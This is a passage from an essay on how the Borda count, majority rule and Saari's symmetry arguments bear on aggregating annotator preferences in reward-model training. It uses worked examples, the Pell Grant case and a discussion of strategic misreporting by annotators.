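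Maskin's defence is that exchangeability alone gives no way to tell which of the two steps is larger, which resembles Borda's own reason for evenly spaced points. Treating the steps as equal is reasonable when there is no information about their sizes, but they may still differ. In the running example, all 55 members of the majority rank *z* below both other answers, so the result depends entirely on the size of the step between their first and second choices. Surveying even a small sample of these members could be more informative than assuming symmetry.

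The example also fits poorly with the model under which the Borda count is exact. If each person's utilities were independent of everyone else's, all six rankings would be equally common on average, and 100 people would almost certainly use more than two of them. The agreement that *x* is better than *z* suggests that the answers differ in quality, so an observer who has seen everyone's rankings no longer has reason to treat the three answers as interchangeable.

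Siththaranjan and colleagues give another condition under which Borda scores rank answers by average utility. Differences from each answer's average, whether between people or between one person's judgements, must be independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, and that distribution must satisfy a mild further assumption. Occasional lapses of attention might produce differences of this kind.

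But under the same condition, the answer with the higher average in each pair also wins a majority. Majority comparisons therefore give the same ranking as Borda, and the Borda winner is also the Condorcet winner. When the two winners differ, as in the running example, the condition must be false. The condition supports using Borda to average out noise, but it doesn't help decide between *x* and *y*.

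### Percentiles and large stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, for any distribution of utilities, an answer's Borda score equals its average percentile. A person's percentile for an answer is the share of rival answers that the person likes less. In the running example, 45 people prefer *x* to both rivals, so its percentile for them is 100%. The other 55 prefer it to only one rival, so its percentile for them is 50%. The average is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.725.

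Average utility and the Borda score are both averages over people, but the Borda score first converts each person's utilities to percentiles. The conversion keeps the order in which a person ranks the answers and discards how strongly they prefer one to another. It also puts everyone on the same scale from 0 to 1, whether their best and worst answers differ by a minor annoyance or a ruined career.

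Ranking compresses extreme values. If a person's utilities across answers follow a bell curve, an average answer is at the 50th percentile, and answers one, two, and three standard deviations better are at about the 84th, 98th, and 99.9th. The first standard deviation adds 34 percentage points and the third adds about 2, although the gain in utility is the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrated the difference in a small experiment with artificial data. They gave each answer a number *a* between 0 and 1. Answers below 0.8 always had utility *a*. Answers from 0.8 upwards had utility 2*a* half the time and 0 otherwise, as might happen if half of a population loved them and the other half found them useless. Average utility is *a* throughout, so the answer at 1 is best. But its Borda score is only 0.55, the same as that of the answer at 0.45, while an answer just below 0.8 scores about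 0.9. The reward model they trained followed the Borda scores closely and diverged from average utility.

### The Pell Grant example

The same compression can harm people who have a lot at stake. The college-admissions assistant described earlier can tell users about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers would rather read about something else, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less often. The majority gain slightly, while some low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

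Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that 80% of customers might be high-income but give no utilities. Suppose that reading about the grant lowers each high-income customer's utility by 1 unit and raises each low-income customer's by 20. Among 100 customers, an answer that mentions the grant then lowers the majority's total utility by 80 units and raises the minority's by 400, so average utility rises by 3.2. But 80% of comparisons favor the answer that leaves out the grant, and the reward model gives that answer the higher score.

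With only two answers, no other answer can be ranked between them, and each one's Borda score is its share of the vote. Adding more answers gives low-income customers a way to show how much they care. Suppose every high-income customer ranks an answer about application essays directly above the grant answer, while the low-income customers, who are outnumbered four to one, prefer the grant answer. For the grant answer to get the higher Borda score, each low-income customer would have to rank at least four other answers between it and the essay answer. With three, the two answers would tie.

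The language model may or may not generate four suitable answers, but a student's need for the grant is the same either way. Ranks can therefore give evidence of how strongly people prefer an answer, but the set of answers limits how precise that evidence is.

### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

If the grant information were instead worth only 2 units to each low-income customer, the minority would gain 40 units from it and the majority would lose 80, so the assistant should leave it out. Every customer would still make the same choice, so we couldn't tell the two situations apart however much of this data we collected.

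Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. It covers any method that learns from pairwise choices without knowing the hidden context behind each one, and that always gives the same scores for the same data. For every such method, even with unlimited choices to learn from, there is some population for which the scores rank the answers differently than average utility does. Replacing the Borda count with another rule of this kind would therefore not remove the problem.

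The Borda score can also err against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it can rank answers wrongly even when, in every pair, most people prefer the answer with the higher average utility. The running example is such a case if the majority's middle answer is worth only 0.1 to them, as in the earlier calculation. If the minority's middle answer is worth 0.5, average utility ranks the answers *y*, *x*, *z*, which is also the order of the majority preferences. The Borda score still puts *x* first, because it counts the majority's middle answer as worth half of the full range when they value it at a tenth.

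Halpern and colleagues explain why the share of pooled choices an answer wins doesn't show how strongly people prefer it, even with just two answers. People with a weak preference are more likely to change their minds from one comparison to the next, so inconsistency can give some information about strength. But in the Bradley–Terry model, a person who already prefers an answer strongly will choose it almost every time, so an even stronger preference barely changes the share.

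In one hypothetical population choosing between answers *a* and *b*, everyone prefers *a* by about 0.4 units and chooses it 60% of the time. In another, three-quarters of people prefer *a* by about 1.4 units and choose it 80% of the time, while the remaining quarter prefer *b* by 10 units and almost never choose *a*. The overall share for *a* is 60% in both, but average utility favours *a* by 0.4 units in the first and *b* by about 1.5 in the second.

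The pooled share would measure the average difference in utility only if the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with strength of preference. Under further assumptions, researchers can prove a bound on how much welfare a rule loses in the worst case, but that bound doesn't show which answer is better in a particular case.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In their artificial experiment, it correctly found wide ranges for the answers above 0.8, so a developer could use it to detect when people value an answer very differently. But the method still learns from pooled comparisons, and the theorem applies to any single score a developer computes from the ranges.

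### Whether extreme preferences should count in full

Ignoring the strength of preferences may also have a benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous". Suppose an answer gave one of 100 customers a gain of 500 units and each of the others a loss of 5. The losses would total 495 units, so average utility would favour the answer even though 99 people were worse off. Under the Borda count, one person among 100 can contribute at most 0.01 to an answer's score, however strongly they feel or claim to feel.

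Limiting the influence of intense preferences is an advantage when people may exaggerate, or when a developer doubts that a few people with intense preferences should decide what everyone gets. But this supports Borda more as a fair or robust procedure than as a measure of welfare. If the 500 units are genuine, limiting their influence lowers average utility. The limit also applies equally to a fanatic and to a student who cannot otherwise afford college.

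A cap on very large utilities could prevent one person from dominating the result while still counting a lost college place for more than a moment's inconvenience. To apply the cap, a developer would need some measure of preference strength beyond the ranking.

### Asking annotators for more

Developers decide what to ask annotators, so they can collect more than a single anonymous choice from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to collect slightly more information. The simplest is to get two comparisons from each annotator and record that both came from the same person.

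This can help distinguish the two populations that each chose *a* 60% of the time. Suppose each person faces the same choice twice, with independent errors. In the population where everyone mildly prefers *a*, 36% of people choose it both times. In the divided population, 48% do, because people who choose *a* once are more likely to choose it again.

Halpern and colleagues describe two studies of this question. Chidambaram and colleagues studied annotators who choose with Bradley–Terry noise, and Ge and colleagues, in a separate paper from their one on unanimity, studied annotators who always choose the answer they prefer. Both groups assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They found that one comparison per person cannot identify the better answer under welfare criteria that favour equality, but that two comparisons per person can reveal how preferences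 are distributed across the population if some mild structural conditions hold. A developer could then choose any welfare function and optimise it directly.

The choice between average utility and Nash welfare matters when two answers have the same average. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 with another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Average utility is the same for both, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities together, is higher for the first, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A single comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences, because each answer wins half the time in both.

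Another proposal is to show people three answers and ask which is best. Halpern and colleagues report that Cherapanamjeri and colleagues found this can identify preferences almost completely under suitable assumptions. Developers could also record how long each choice takes, because response times can help show how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not. This would require no extra questions, though a slow response might also be due to a long answer or a distracted annotator.

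None of these methods solves the problem of comparing preference strength between people. If someone always chooses the answer they prefer, multiplying all their utilities by ten changes none of their choices. When choices are noisy, more consistent choices imply a stronger preference under the Bradley–Terry model, so a careful annotator with a mild preference can look like a careless annotator with a strong one. A developer would still need to put everyone's utilities on a common scale, for example by assigning the same two utilities to each person's best and worst answers.

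Even on that scale, better data could correct a mistake that a developer cannot detect from ranks alone. In the running example, it could show whether the majority values its second choice at 0.9 or 0.1, and therefore whether *x* or *y* has the higher average. Maskin's view that rankings are the only evidence of preference strength is more persuasive for a national election than for a training project, where the developer can pay the same person to answer a second question.

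## Whether Borda protects minorities from majorities

Under majority rule, 51 people out of 100 can settle every question on which they agree, even if they care little and the other 49 object strongly. Some people defend the Borda count because it denies a bare majority this power. In the running example, 55% of people rank *y* first, but *y* loses to *x* because the other 45% rank *y* last.

This defence could succeed even if ranks were a poor guide to how strongly people feel. Someone who expects to be in the minority on some questions has a reason to want limits on majorities, even if those limits don't raise average utility. The argument therefore bears more on whether Borda is fair than on whether it measures welfare.

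Baharad and Nitzan (2002), in *Ameliorating Majority Decisiveness through Expression of Preference Intensity*, examined this power of a simple majority, which they call majority decisiveness. Requiring a larger majority is a common remedy, but it favours one option in advance, usually the status quo. Another is constitutional protections, which favour the minority. Baharad and Nitzan looked for an unbiased remedy and found that rules awarding points by rank can soften majority decisiveness, even when voters coordinate strategically to varying degrees.

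They consider majority decisiveness less dangerous than the tyranny of the majority, in which one permanent group keeps winning. A majority on one question may break up on the next, and its aims aren't necessarily unjust. A reward model that follows Borda scores weakens majorities on each prompt separately. It has no record of who lost on earlier prompts, so it can't compensate people who lose repeatedly.

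### How large a majority must be

Suppose a share *p* of people rank *y* first among *m* answers. The most dangerous rival, *x*, is one that all of these people rank second and everyone else ranks first, with *y* last. Each member of the majority then gives *y* one point more than *x*, and each member of the minority gives *x* *m* − 1 points more than *y*. So *y* wins only if

*p* > (1 − *p*) × (*m* − 1), which simplifies to *p* > (*m* − 1) / *m*

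With three answers, an answer is certain to win only if more than two-thirds of people rank it first. The running example is the worst case for the majority's first choice, so *y* would need 67 first places out of 100 and has only 55. With ten answers, the threshold is 90%.

A majority below the threshold can still win, and often will, but above it the rest of the population can no longer prevent the win. The threshold is considerably lower if the majority has no agreed second choice. When its members spread their lower places evenly over the other answers, each of them gives *y* an average lead of *m*/2 points over any rival, and the threshold becomes 2(*m* − 1) / (3*m* − 2).

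| Number of answers | Threshold if the majority agrees on second place | Threshold if the majority spreads its lower places evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 64.3% |
| 100 | 99% | 66.4% |

The lower thresholds apply whether members of the majority honestly disagree about the other answers or agree to spread their votes across them. A coordinated majority of more than two-thirds can therefore always make its preferred answer win, however many answers there are.

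### When there are many possible answers

A language model can produce so many answers to a prompt that Halpern and colleagues call the set effectively unbounded. With that many answers, the Borda count seems to give minorities an absurd amount of influence. If there are 1,000 answers, one person who ranks *x* first and *y* last cancels out 999 people who rank *y* first and *x* second.

But those 999 people would all have to rank *x* second out of 1,000 answers. Suppose instead that 90% of people rank *y* first, and the other 10% rank *x* first and *y* last. Then *x* wins only if the majority, on average, places it above about 89% of the answers. So a minority of this size can replace the majority's favourite only with an answer the majority ranks nearly as high, not one it ranks in the middle.

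A large set of answers makes it more likely that such a replacement exists. For example, most people might slightly prefer a recipe that uses wine, while a few who don't drink rank it last. A version that suggests stock as a substitute could rank near the top for both groups. The majority loses little if that version is chosen, which is the result that defenders of Borda have in mind. However, a high percentile doesn't guarantee high utility if most of the other answers are poor.

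### Why a minority has no veto

The 45 people in the running example defeat *y* partly because everyone else makes it easy for them. Suppose the same 45% ranked *y* last, but people disagreed about the alternative:

- 28 people rank the answers *y*, *x*, *z*
- 27 rank them *y*, *z*, *x*
- 23 rank them *x*, *z*, *y*
- 22 rank them *z*, *x*, *y*

Now *y* wins with 110 points, against 96 for *x* and 94 for *z*. The minority objects to *y* as much as before, but its points and the majority's second-place points no longer all go to one rival. Only a majority can be sure of blocking an answer by ranking it last. An answer that more than half of people rank last gets less than half of the maximum points. That is below the average for all answers, so at least one other answer must beat it.

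The Borda count also does not protect what a minority most wants. If 55 people rank the answers *y*, *z*, *x* and 45 rank them *x*, *z*, *y*, then *y* gets 110 points, *z* gets 100 and *x* gets 90. The minority's favourite comes last because the majority ranks it last. Adding two more answers that everyone ranks just below *z* changes the scores to 220 for *y*, 300 for *z* and 180 for *x*. Now *z* wins, although nobody ranks it first, and the minority avoids its worst outcome.

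This is enough for some minorities. People who find an answer insulting, for example, may only want the model to say something else. But people who need a particular piece of information gain nothing from a compromise that leaves it out.

### Prompts with only two answers

With only two answers, the Borda count is the same as majority rule, so a 51% majority decides the outcome. That is why it did not protect low-income students in the two-answer version of the Pell Grant example.

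Showing annotators two answers at a time doesn't by itself have this effect, because an answer can be compared with many others across the dataset. But Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which Siththaranjan and colleagues used in an experiment, has only two candidates for the final response in each conversation. A group that strongly objects to one of them has no other answers to rank above it, so it can't show how strong its objection is. Any protection has to come from what the reward model learns on other prompts.

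The experiment gives some idea of how pooled training treats a strong objection. Annotators were told to choose the more helpful response in half of the HH-RLHF comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them with jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful response above a safe one for 3.7% of the prompts, and the model trained only on helpfulness did so for 52.4%. The model trained on both did so for 25.1%, so the harmlessness judgements in half of its training data didn't work as a veto.

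Siththaranjan and colleagues also tried a rule closer to a veto, which ranks responses by the low end of the range of scores that their distributional method gives each one. A response that one group of annotators would condemn then scores badly even if the other group likes it. For one version of the method, this cut the rate of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4%, and the model judged helpfulness as accurately as before. The two groups followed different instructions and were equal in size, so the result may not carry over to a small group with unusual opinions. But it shows that a developer who wants to protect objectors has more direct methods than the Borda count.

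Voting theorists have proposed remedies for the two-option case as well. In *Majority Measures*, Balinski and Laraki (2015) challenge majority rule even with only two candidates. They favour a method in which voters evaluate each candidate separately. They say that it agrees with majority rule when the electorate is polarized, and that it meets the political scientist Robert Dahl's requirement that an apathetic majority should not defeat an intense minority. Alessandra Casella's storable votes let people save votes from decisions they care little about and use them on later ones. Unlike the Borda count, storable votes could help a group that keeps losing, although developers would have to track each annotator across prompts.

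### Whether compromise answers are bland

Halpern and colleagues write that the Borda count favours broad acceptability over depth of support, so it ranks divisive answers lower. They credit Balinski and Laraki with the classic criticism that this gives bland answers an advantage over distinctive ones that many people love and many others hate.

The advantage can be very large. Suppose 100 people rank ten answers and all put the same one second, giving it 800 points. A distinctive answer that 88 people rank first and 12 rank last gets 792 points and loses. It would need an 89th first place to win. With only three answers, a universal second choice gets 100 points and loses to any answer that more than half of people rank first.

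Whether this matters depends on how good the second choice is. Balinski and Laraki object in *Judge* that ranks don't show this, because two voters may rank the same candidate second when one thinks highly of the candidate and the other thinks very little of them. In an experiment they cite, which ran alongside the 2007 French presidential election, a third of the voters had no single favourite, and voters differed considerably in how much merit they saw in the candidates they ranked first or second. An answer that everyone ranks second might therefore be excellent, or it might be a vague reply that avoids the faults of the other eight but that nobody finds useful.

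Defenders of Borda can reply that a shared system ought to favour broad acceptability. If everyone gets the same answer, people who hate it can't choose another, and a model that pleases 88 users while offending 12 may do more harm than one that mildly satisfies all 100. The argument is most persuasive for questions about religion or politics, where an answer that takes sides could make some users feel that the model isn't meant for them. It is weaker for jokes and poems, since a joke that offends nobody is often not funny. It is also weaker if developers can give different groups different systems.

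The Borda count applies the same preference for compromise to every kind of prompt, but it can still choose an answer that some group hates. With three answers, any answer that more than two-thirds of people rank first is certain to win, so one that 70% rank first wins even if the other 30% rank it last.

### Comparing the two kinds of failure

Majority rule can ignore a minority's stronger preferences, and the Borda count can overrule a majority. In *Balancing Democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan try to compare how serious these problems are when the two rules disagree about a pair of options. They measure the first by the gap between the options' Borda scores, as a fraction of the higher score, and the second by the gap in size between the majority and the minority, as a fraction of the majority.

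In the running example, choosing *y* gives up 35 of the 145 points that *x* scores, or 24%. Choosing *x* overrules a majority of 55 people whose lead is 10, or 18% of the majority. The percentage is smaller for *x*, which is Borda's choice, so the comparison favours Borda.

Majority rule did better than Borda in Nitzan and Nitzan's simulations. They placed voters and candidates at random points in a space and assumed that voters prefer nearby candidates. They generated 100,000 sets of preferences, with 3 to 10 candidates and 3 to 51 voters. The two rules disagreed about only 2% to 10% of pairs of candidates, but Borda had the higher average cost wherever they did. With 51 voters, its cost was 1.10 times that of majority rule for three candidates and 1.76 times for ten.

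This is weak evidence against Borda, because the measure depends on how many points last place gets, which is arbitrary. Nitzan and Nitzan give it none. Borda gave it one, which adds 100 points to every total in the running example without changing any lead. The loss from choosing *y* then falls to 35 out of 245, or 14%, and the comparison favours majority rule instead. The extra point changes neither anyone's ranking nor the outcome of the vote, so it shouldn't determine which rule is judged more harmful.

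Plurality voting, which ignores everything below first place, also scores above majority rule in the simulations. Few people who worry about intense minorities would accept that result. The method gives equal weight to respecting majorities and respecting strong preferences, so someone who weighted them differently could reach a different verdict from the same simulations. Nitzan and Nitzan also leave out strategic voting, which may be the most serious difficulty for a rule that protects objectors.

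### How misreporting works

So far, the 45 people in the running example have honestly ranked the answers *x*, *z*, *y*. Suppose their true ranking is instead *x*, *y*, *z*. They have no great objection to *y*, and everyone agrees that *z* is the worst answer. Then *y* wins, as the discussion of IIA showed. But if the 45 pretend that *y* is their last choice, it loses 45 points and *x* wins.

| Answer | Everyone honest | The 45 move *y* to last place |
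|---|---|---|
| *x* | 145 | 145 |
| *y* | 155 | 110 |
| *z* | 0 | 45 |

The resulting data are identical to those of the original example, so a developer can't tell from them whether the 45 strongly dislike *y* or are pretending to. Since the Borda count uses only reported rankings, it can't protect people who sincerely rank *y* last without giving the same help to people who rank it last insincerely.

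Majorities can misreport too. If the 55 respond by moving *x* to last place, the scores become 110 for *y*, 100 for *z* and 90 for *x*, and *y* wins again. With more answers, misreporting by both groups can hurt everyone. Suppose there are five answers, and everyone prefers *x* and *y* to the other three, including *z*. If the 55 report *y* first and *x* last, the 45 report the opposite, and both groups put *z* second, then *z* wins with 300 points, against 220 for *y* and 180 for *x*.

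In pairwise comparisons, an annotator from the minority has no reason to lie when choosing between *x* and *y*, but is tempted to lie when choosing between *y* and *z*, because choosing *z* lowers the score of *y*. The lie doesn't look suspicious, since an annotator who always chooses *z* over *y* still has a consistent ranking.

### How likely annotators are to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may have an incentive to misreport their preferences, but they base this on voting theory, not on observations of annotators. The best evidence that people act on such incentives comes from settings where they have an obvious interest in the result. In 1991, for example, legislators in Kiribati used a version of the Borda count to choose candidates for a presidential election, and extensive strategic voting kept two of the most popular contenders off the final ballot.

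Balinski and Laraki describe similar behaviour in figure skating, where a statistical analysis found that judges seemed to vote in national blocs or trade votes. They also show that if numerical grades had been averaged in one 2001 competition, each of the nine judges could have produced their own preferred order of the top six skaters by changing only their own grades. They consider methods that add up such grades more open to manipulation than any other. The Borda count also adds up points, but it gives a judge less freedom because the judge can only rearrange a fixed set of points.

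Paid annotators have less reason to misreport their preferences than legislators or judges do. Many will never use the model they help to train. They usually don't know how others will choose or which answers others will compare, so it is hard for them to tell which lie would help. Customers who rate a product they use every day have more reason to misreport, as do companies or political groups that want a model to describe them favorably. A developer who collects feedback from the public should therefore worry about misreporting more than one who hires annotators for a short project.

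Donald Saari, a mathematician and one of the Borda count's leading modern defenders, claims that it resists small manipulations. The running example partly supports this. Each member of the minority who moves *y* from second place to last takes one point from it, so 11 of the 45 would have to lie for *x* to overtake *y*. But this resistance, too, depends on the number of answers. With ten answers, the same move takes eight points from *y*, so two people could reverse a ten-point lead.

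Resistance to small manipulations also matters less in training than in an election. A few dishonest votes have no effect on an election if the winner stays the same. In training with a drift penalty, however, the outcome depends on the size of the gap between scores, so a single annotator who lies about *y* can make the model slightly less likely to give it, even if the order stays the same.

Replacing the Borda count with another voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. Balinski and Laraki cite a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite about rules that use rankings to choose one winner from three or more candidates. If such a rule always elects a candidate whom everyone ranks first, and no single voter dictates the result, then some voter will sometimes gain by lying. At the time of the 2002 Winter Olympics skating scandal, the sport ranked skaters by how many rivals each had beaten by majority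 vote and used the Borda count only to break ties.

The theorem doesn't rule out strategy-proof learning from feedback if developers ask for something other than rankings, or if they can assume that people's preferences follow a restricted pattern. For example, they could ask for grades and score each answer by its median grade. Someone who has already graded an answer below the median can't lower the median by exaggerating. But this resistance to strategy hurts minorities. If 55% of people give *y* the top grade, its median is the top grade whatever the other 45% report, so even their sincere objections don't affect its score.

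## Saari's argument from symmetry

Maskin derives the Borda count from conditions on what may affect the social ranking of two options, while Saari starts from groups of voters who, in his view, should not affect the result. He thinks two voters with opposite rankings should cancel each other out, and so should any group whose rankings, taken together, favour no option. Among rules that award points by rank, only Borda respects both kinds of cancellation. The argument doesn't rely on strength of preference, so it might persuade people who doubt that ranks reveal it.

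### When opposite rankings cancel

Saari (2022), in *Selecting a voting method*, imagines 15 people choosing a drink for their group:

- 6 people rank the drinks milk, wine, beer
- 5 rank them beer, wine, milk
- 4 rank them wine, beer, milk

If each person votes only for a favourite, milk wins with 6 votes, beer gets 5 and wine comes last with 4. But head to head, wine would beat milk by 9 votes to 6 and beer by 10 to 5. Wine also wins the Borda count, with 19 points against 14 for beer and 12 for milk.

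The rankings "milk, wine, beer" and "beer, wine, milk" are exact opposites, so five people from the largest group can be paired with the five who put beer first. If these ten people leave, that leaves one person who ranks milk first and four who rank wine first, and wine is the obvious choice. Wine still leads beer by 5 Borda points and milk by 7, and the majority margins don't change either. But wine now wins the plurality vote by 4 to 1, so milk won before only because plurality voting didn't cancel out the ten opposite rankings.

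The same reasoning excludes every other way of awarding points by rank. Suppose first place is worth 1 point, second place *s* points and last place nothing. Two people with opposite rankings of three options together give 1 point to each person's favourite and 2*s* points to the option in the middle. The three totals are equal only if *s* is 1/2, as in the Borda count.

In an earlier paper, *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (1999), Saari challenges anyone who prefers another value of *s* to say whether B should win or lose, and by how much, when one person ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. He also describes 16 voters whose rankings form eight opposite pairs. Plurality voting gives A 8 votes, B 5 and C 3, and it gives the same result if every voter reverses their ranking.

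Opposite rankings cancel less completely in training than in an election. Suppose 50 people who rank the answers *x*, *y*, *z* and 50 who rank them *z*, *y*, *x* join the 100 people in the running example. The newcomers split evenly on every comparison, so the order of the Borda scores stays the same. But the pooled shares all move towards 50%, and the fitted gap between *x* and *y* shrinks from 0.53 to about 0.24. With the same original language model and β = 5, the trained model would then produce *x* about 34% of the time instead of 70%. A developer who noticed the change could compensate by raising β.

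### When cycles cancel

Saari argues that a full cycle of rankings should also cancel. If one person ranks the answers *x*, *y*, *z*, another *y*, *z*, *x* and a third *z*, *x*, *y*, no answer has an advantage. Rules that award points by rank give all three answers equal totals, so the rankings cancel, but pairwise voting produces the majority cycle described earlier.

This gives Saari a response to the example that Condorcet published against Borda in 1785. The 81 voters in it rank three candidates as follows:

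| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 |
| B, A, C | 29 |
| B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| A, C, B | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 |

Candidate A beats B by 41 votes to 40 and is the Condorcet winner, but B wins the Borda count. The votes include ten cycles of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and one cycle of ACB, CBA and BAC. Removing these 33 voters leaves 28 who rank the candidates BAC and 20 who rank them ABC, so B now wins by any reasonable method, including a majority vote. Saari sees this as a fault in Condorcet's method, because A wins only through voters whose rankings should have cancelled out.

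The running example has no full cycle to remove, because nobody ranks the answers *z*, *y*, *x*, but adding a cycle shows the same effect. Suppose 33 people join, with 11 ranking the answers *x*, *y*, *z*, 11 ranking them *y*, *z*, *x* and 11 ranking them *z*, *x*, *y*. Each answer gains 33 Borda points, so the differences between their scores stay the same. But *x* now beats *y* by 67 votes to 66 and *z* by 111 to 22, so *x* replaces *y* as the Condorcet winner. The new group would produce a three-way tie on its own, yet adding it changes the result, which Peyton Young's consistency axiom would also forbid.

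Pairwise voting thus cancels opposites but not cycles, and plurality voting does the reverse. Saari shows that with three options, these two kinds of cancellation account for every disagreement among pairwise voting and the rules that award points by rank. He splits any collection of rankings into four parts. The first produces the same ranking under all these rules, and the second produces ties under all of them. The third, made of opposites, affects only the rules other than Borda that award points by rank. The fourth, made of cycles, affects only pairwise voting.

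### Separating the cycle from the running example

The margin of one answer over another is the number of people who prefer it minus the number who prefer the other. In the running example, the margins are −10 for *x* over *y*, +10 for *y* over *z* and +100 for *x* over *z*. If margins behaved like distances along a line, the first two would add up to the third. Saari calls this property additive transitivity. Here they add up to 0, which is 100 short. Spreading the shortfall evenly over the three comparisons separates the margins into a part that adds up and a cycle:

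| Comparison | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* over *y* | −10 | +23.3 | −33.3 |
| *y* over *z* | +10 | +43.3 | −33.3 |
| *x* over *z* | +100 | +66.7 | +33.3 |

In the cyclic part, *y* beats *x*, *x* beats *z* and *z* beats *y*, each by 33.3. Without the cyclic part, *x* beats *y* by 23.3, and pairwise voting ranks the answers *x*, *y*, *z*, as Borda does. The two methods agree in this way for any rankings of three options, because each margin in the transitive part is two-thirds of the gap in Borda points. Here *x*, *y* and *z* had 145, 110 and 45 points, so the gaps are 35 between *x* and *y*, 65 between *y* and *z*, and 100 between *x* and *z*.

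Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, had already published such a decomposition, using a technique that electrical engineers apply to currents in a circuit. He showed that majority preferences form a cycle when the cyclic part is large compared with the differences in Borda scores, which otherwise hide it. In the running example, the cyclic part is large enough to change the winner but too small to produce a majority cycle. With the same transitive part, *x* would be the Condorcet winner if the cyclic part were smaller than 23.3. If it were larger than 43.3, *z* would beat *y* and there would be no Condorcet winner.

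### Why one score per answer cannot represent a cycle

The gaps between a reward model's scores always add up to zero around a loop:

(score of *x* − score of *y*) + (score of *y* − score of *z*) + (score of *z* − score of *x*) = 0

The cyclic part of the margins adds up to −100 around the same loop, so no set of scores can reproduce it. If a developer fitted scores to the three margins by least squares, the gaps between those scores would equal the transitive part.

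The Bradley–Terry model relates scores to shares by a curve, so its fit differs slightly, but it also cannot represent a cycle. In the running example, it overestimates the share of wins for *x* against *y*, *y* against *z* and *z* against *x* by about 18 percentage points each. With three answers, any errors must run the same way round the loop if the model predicts each answer's average share correctly, because the errors in that answer's two comparisons must then cancel out.

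This explains why reward models lose the cyclic part, but it doesn't show that losing it is good. Scores of 3 for *y*, 2 for *x* and 1 for *z* would represent the majority's ranking but fit the sizes of the margins badly. A developer who cared more about the order of each pair than about the sizes might accept that. The limits of a single score therefore don't settle whether *x* or *y* should come first.

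### Where Condorcet winners and losers rank

Borda scores are still closely related to majority comparisons. The average of all the Borda scores is 0.5, because the two shares in any comparison add up to 1. A Condorcet winner gets more than half of the choices against every rival, so its average share is always above 0.5. A Condorcet loser, which loses to every rival by a majority, always scores below 0.5. In the running example, *y* scores 0.55 and *z*, which loses to both other answers, scores 0.225.

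It follows that Borda never puts a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first, and always ranks the winner above the loser. According to Saari, no other rule that awards points by rank can guarantee this. In the drinks example, plurality voting put wine last although it was the Condorcet winner. In another of his examples, 100 people rank five actors, and everyone puts one called Smith second. Smith would beat each of the others head-to-head, but plurality voting ranks Smith last because he gets no first places. The plurality winner would lose head-to-head to each of the others.

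The guarantee is weak when there are many answers. Suppose 51 people rank *y* first out of ten answers and 49 rank it last. Everyone ranks *z* below the other eight, and opinion within each group is evenly split on the order of those eight. Then *y* beats every other answer by 51 to 49 and gets 459 points. The eight answers get about 499 each and *z* gets 49, so the Condorcet winner comes ninth out of ten. Its score is still above the average of 450, but that would do little to satisfy someone who thinks a majority is entitled to its favourite.

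### The charge that pairwise voting loses information

Saari also tries to explain why pairwise voting goes wrong. A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Checking this requires all three choices from the same person. A rule that totals the votes on each pair separately discards the information about which choices came from the same person.

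The running example has the same pairwise totals as a different group of 100 people. Suppose 10 of them rank the answers *y*, *x*, *z* and 45 rank them *x*, *y*, *z*. The remaining 45 have no ranking, because each prefers *y* to *x*, *x* to *z* and *z* to *y*. In both groups, 55 people prefer *y* to *x*, 55 prefer *y* to *z* and all 100 prefer *x* to *z*.

Saari applies this to the three rankings that form a full cycle. Their pairwise choices can be recombined in four other ways, each of which includes at least one person with cyclic preferences. In three of them, two people have opposite rankings and cancel, so the cyclic person decides. In the fourth, all three people are cyclic and two of them agree. A cyclic result would be appropriate in all four cases, and Saari thinks pairwise voting produces a cycle because it cannot exclude these cases. He concludes that whenever Borda and Condorcet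 disagree, Condorcet's method partly discards the assumption that voters are rational.

Saari explains Arrow's theorem the same way. IIA excludes the other comparisons that would show whether people's preferences are transitive. If the rankings have no cyclic part, Borda satisfies IIA, because it then agrees with pairwise voting. But whether there is a cyclic part depends on the other options. When the 45 people in the running example move *z* to last place, the transitive part of the margin between *x* and *y* changes from +23.3 to −6.7. Saari's result describes cases in which Borda doesn't conflict with IIA, and the running example isn't one of them.

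In his 2022 article, Saari compares separate pairwise votes to departments that don't share what they know. Ten people rank six candidates in the order Ann, Barb, Connie, Deanna, Elaine, Fred. Another ten use the same order but move Ann to the end, and the last ten move Ann and then Barb to the end. All 30 prefer Connie, Deanna and Elaine to Fred. But if Deanna first faces Elaine, and each winner then faces Connie, Barb, Ann and Fred in turn, Fred wins the final vote by 20 to 10. Adding up each candidate's votes against all the others puts Connie first with 120 and Fred last with 30.

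The example is a good argument against a series of knockout votes. It is a weaker argument against methods that use all the pairwise results together, since those results would show that everyone prefers Elaine to Fred.

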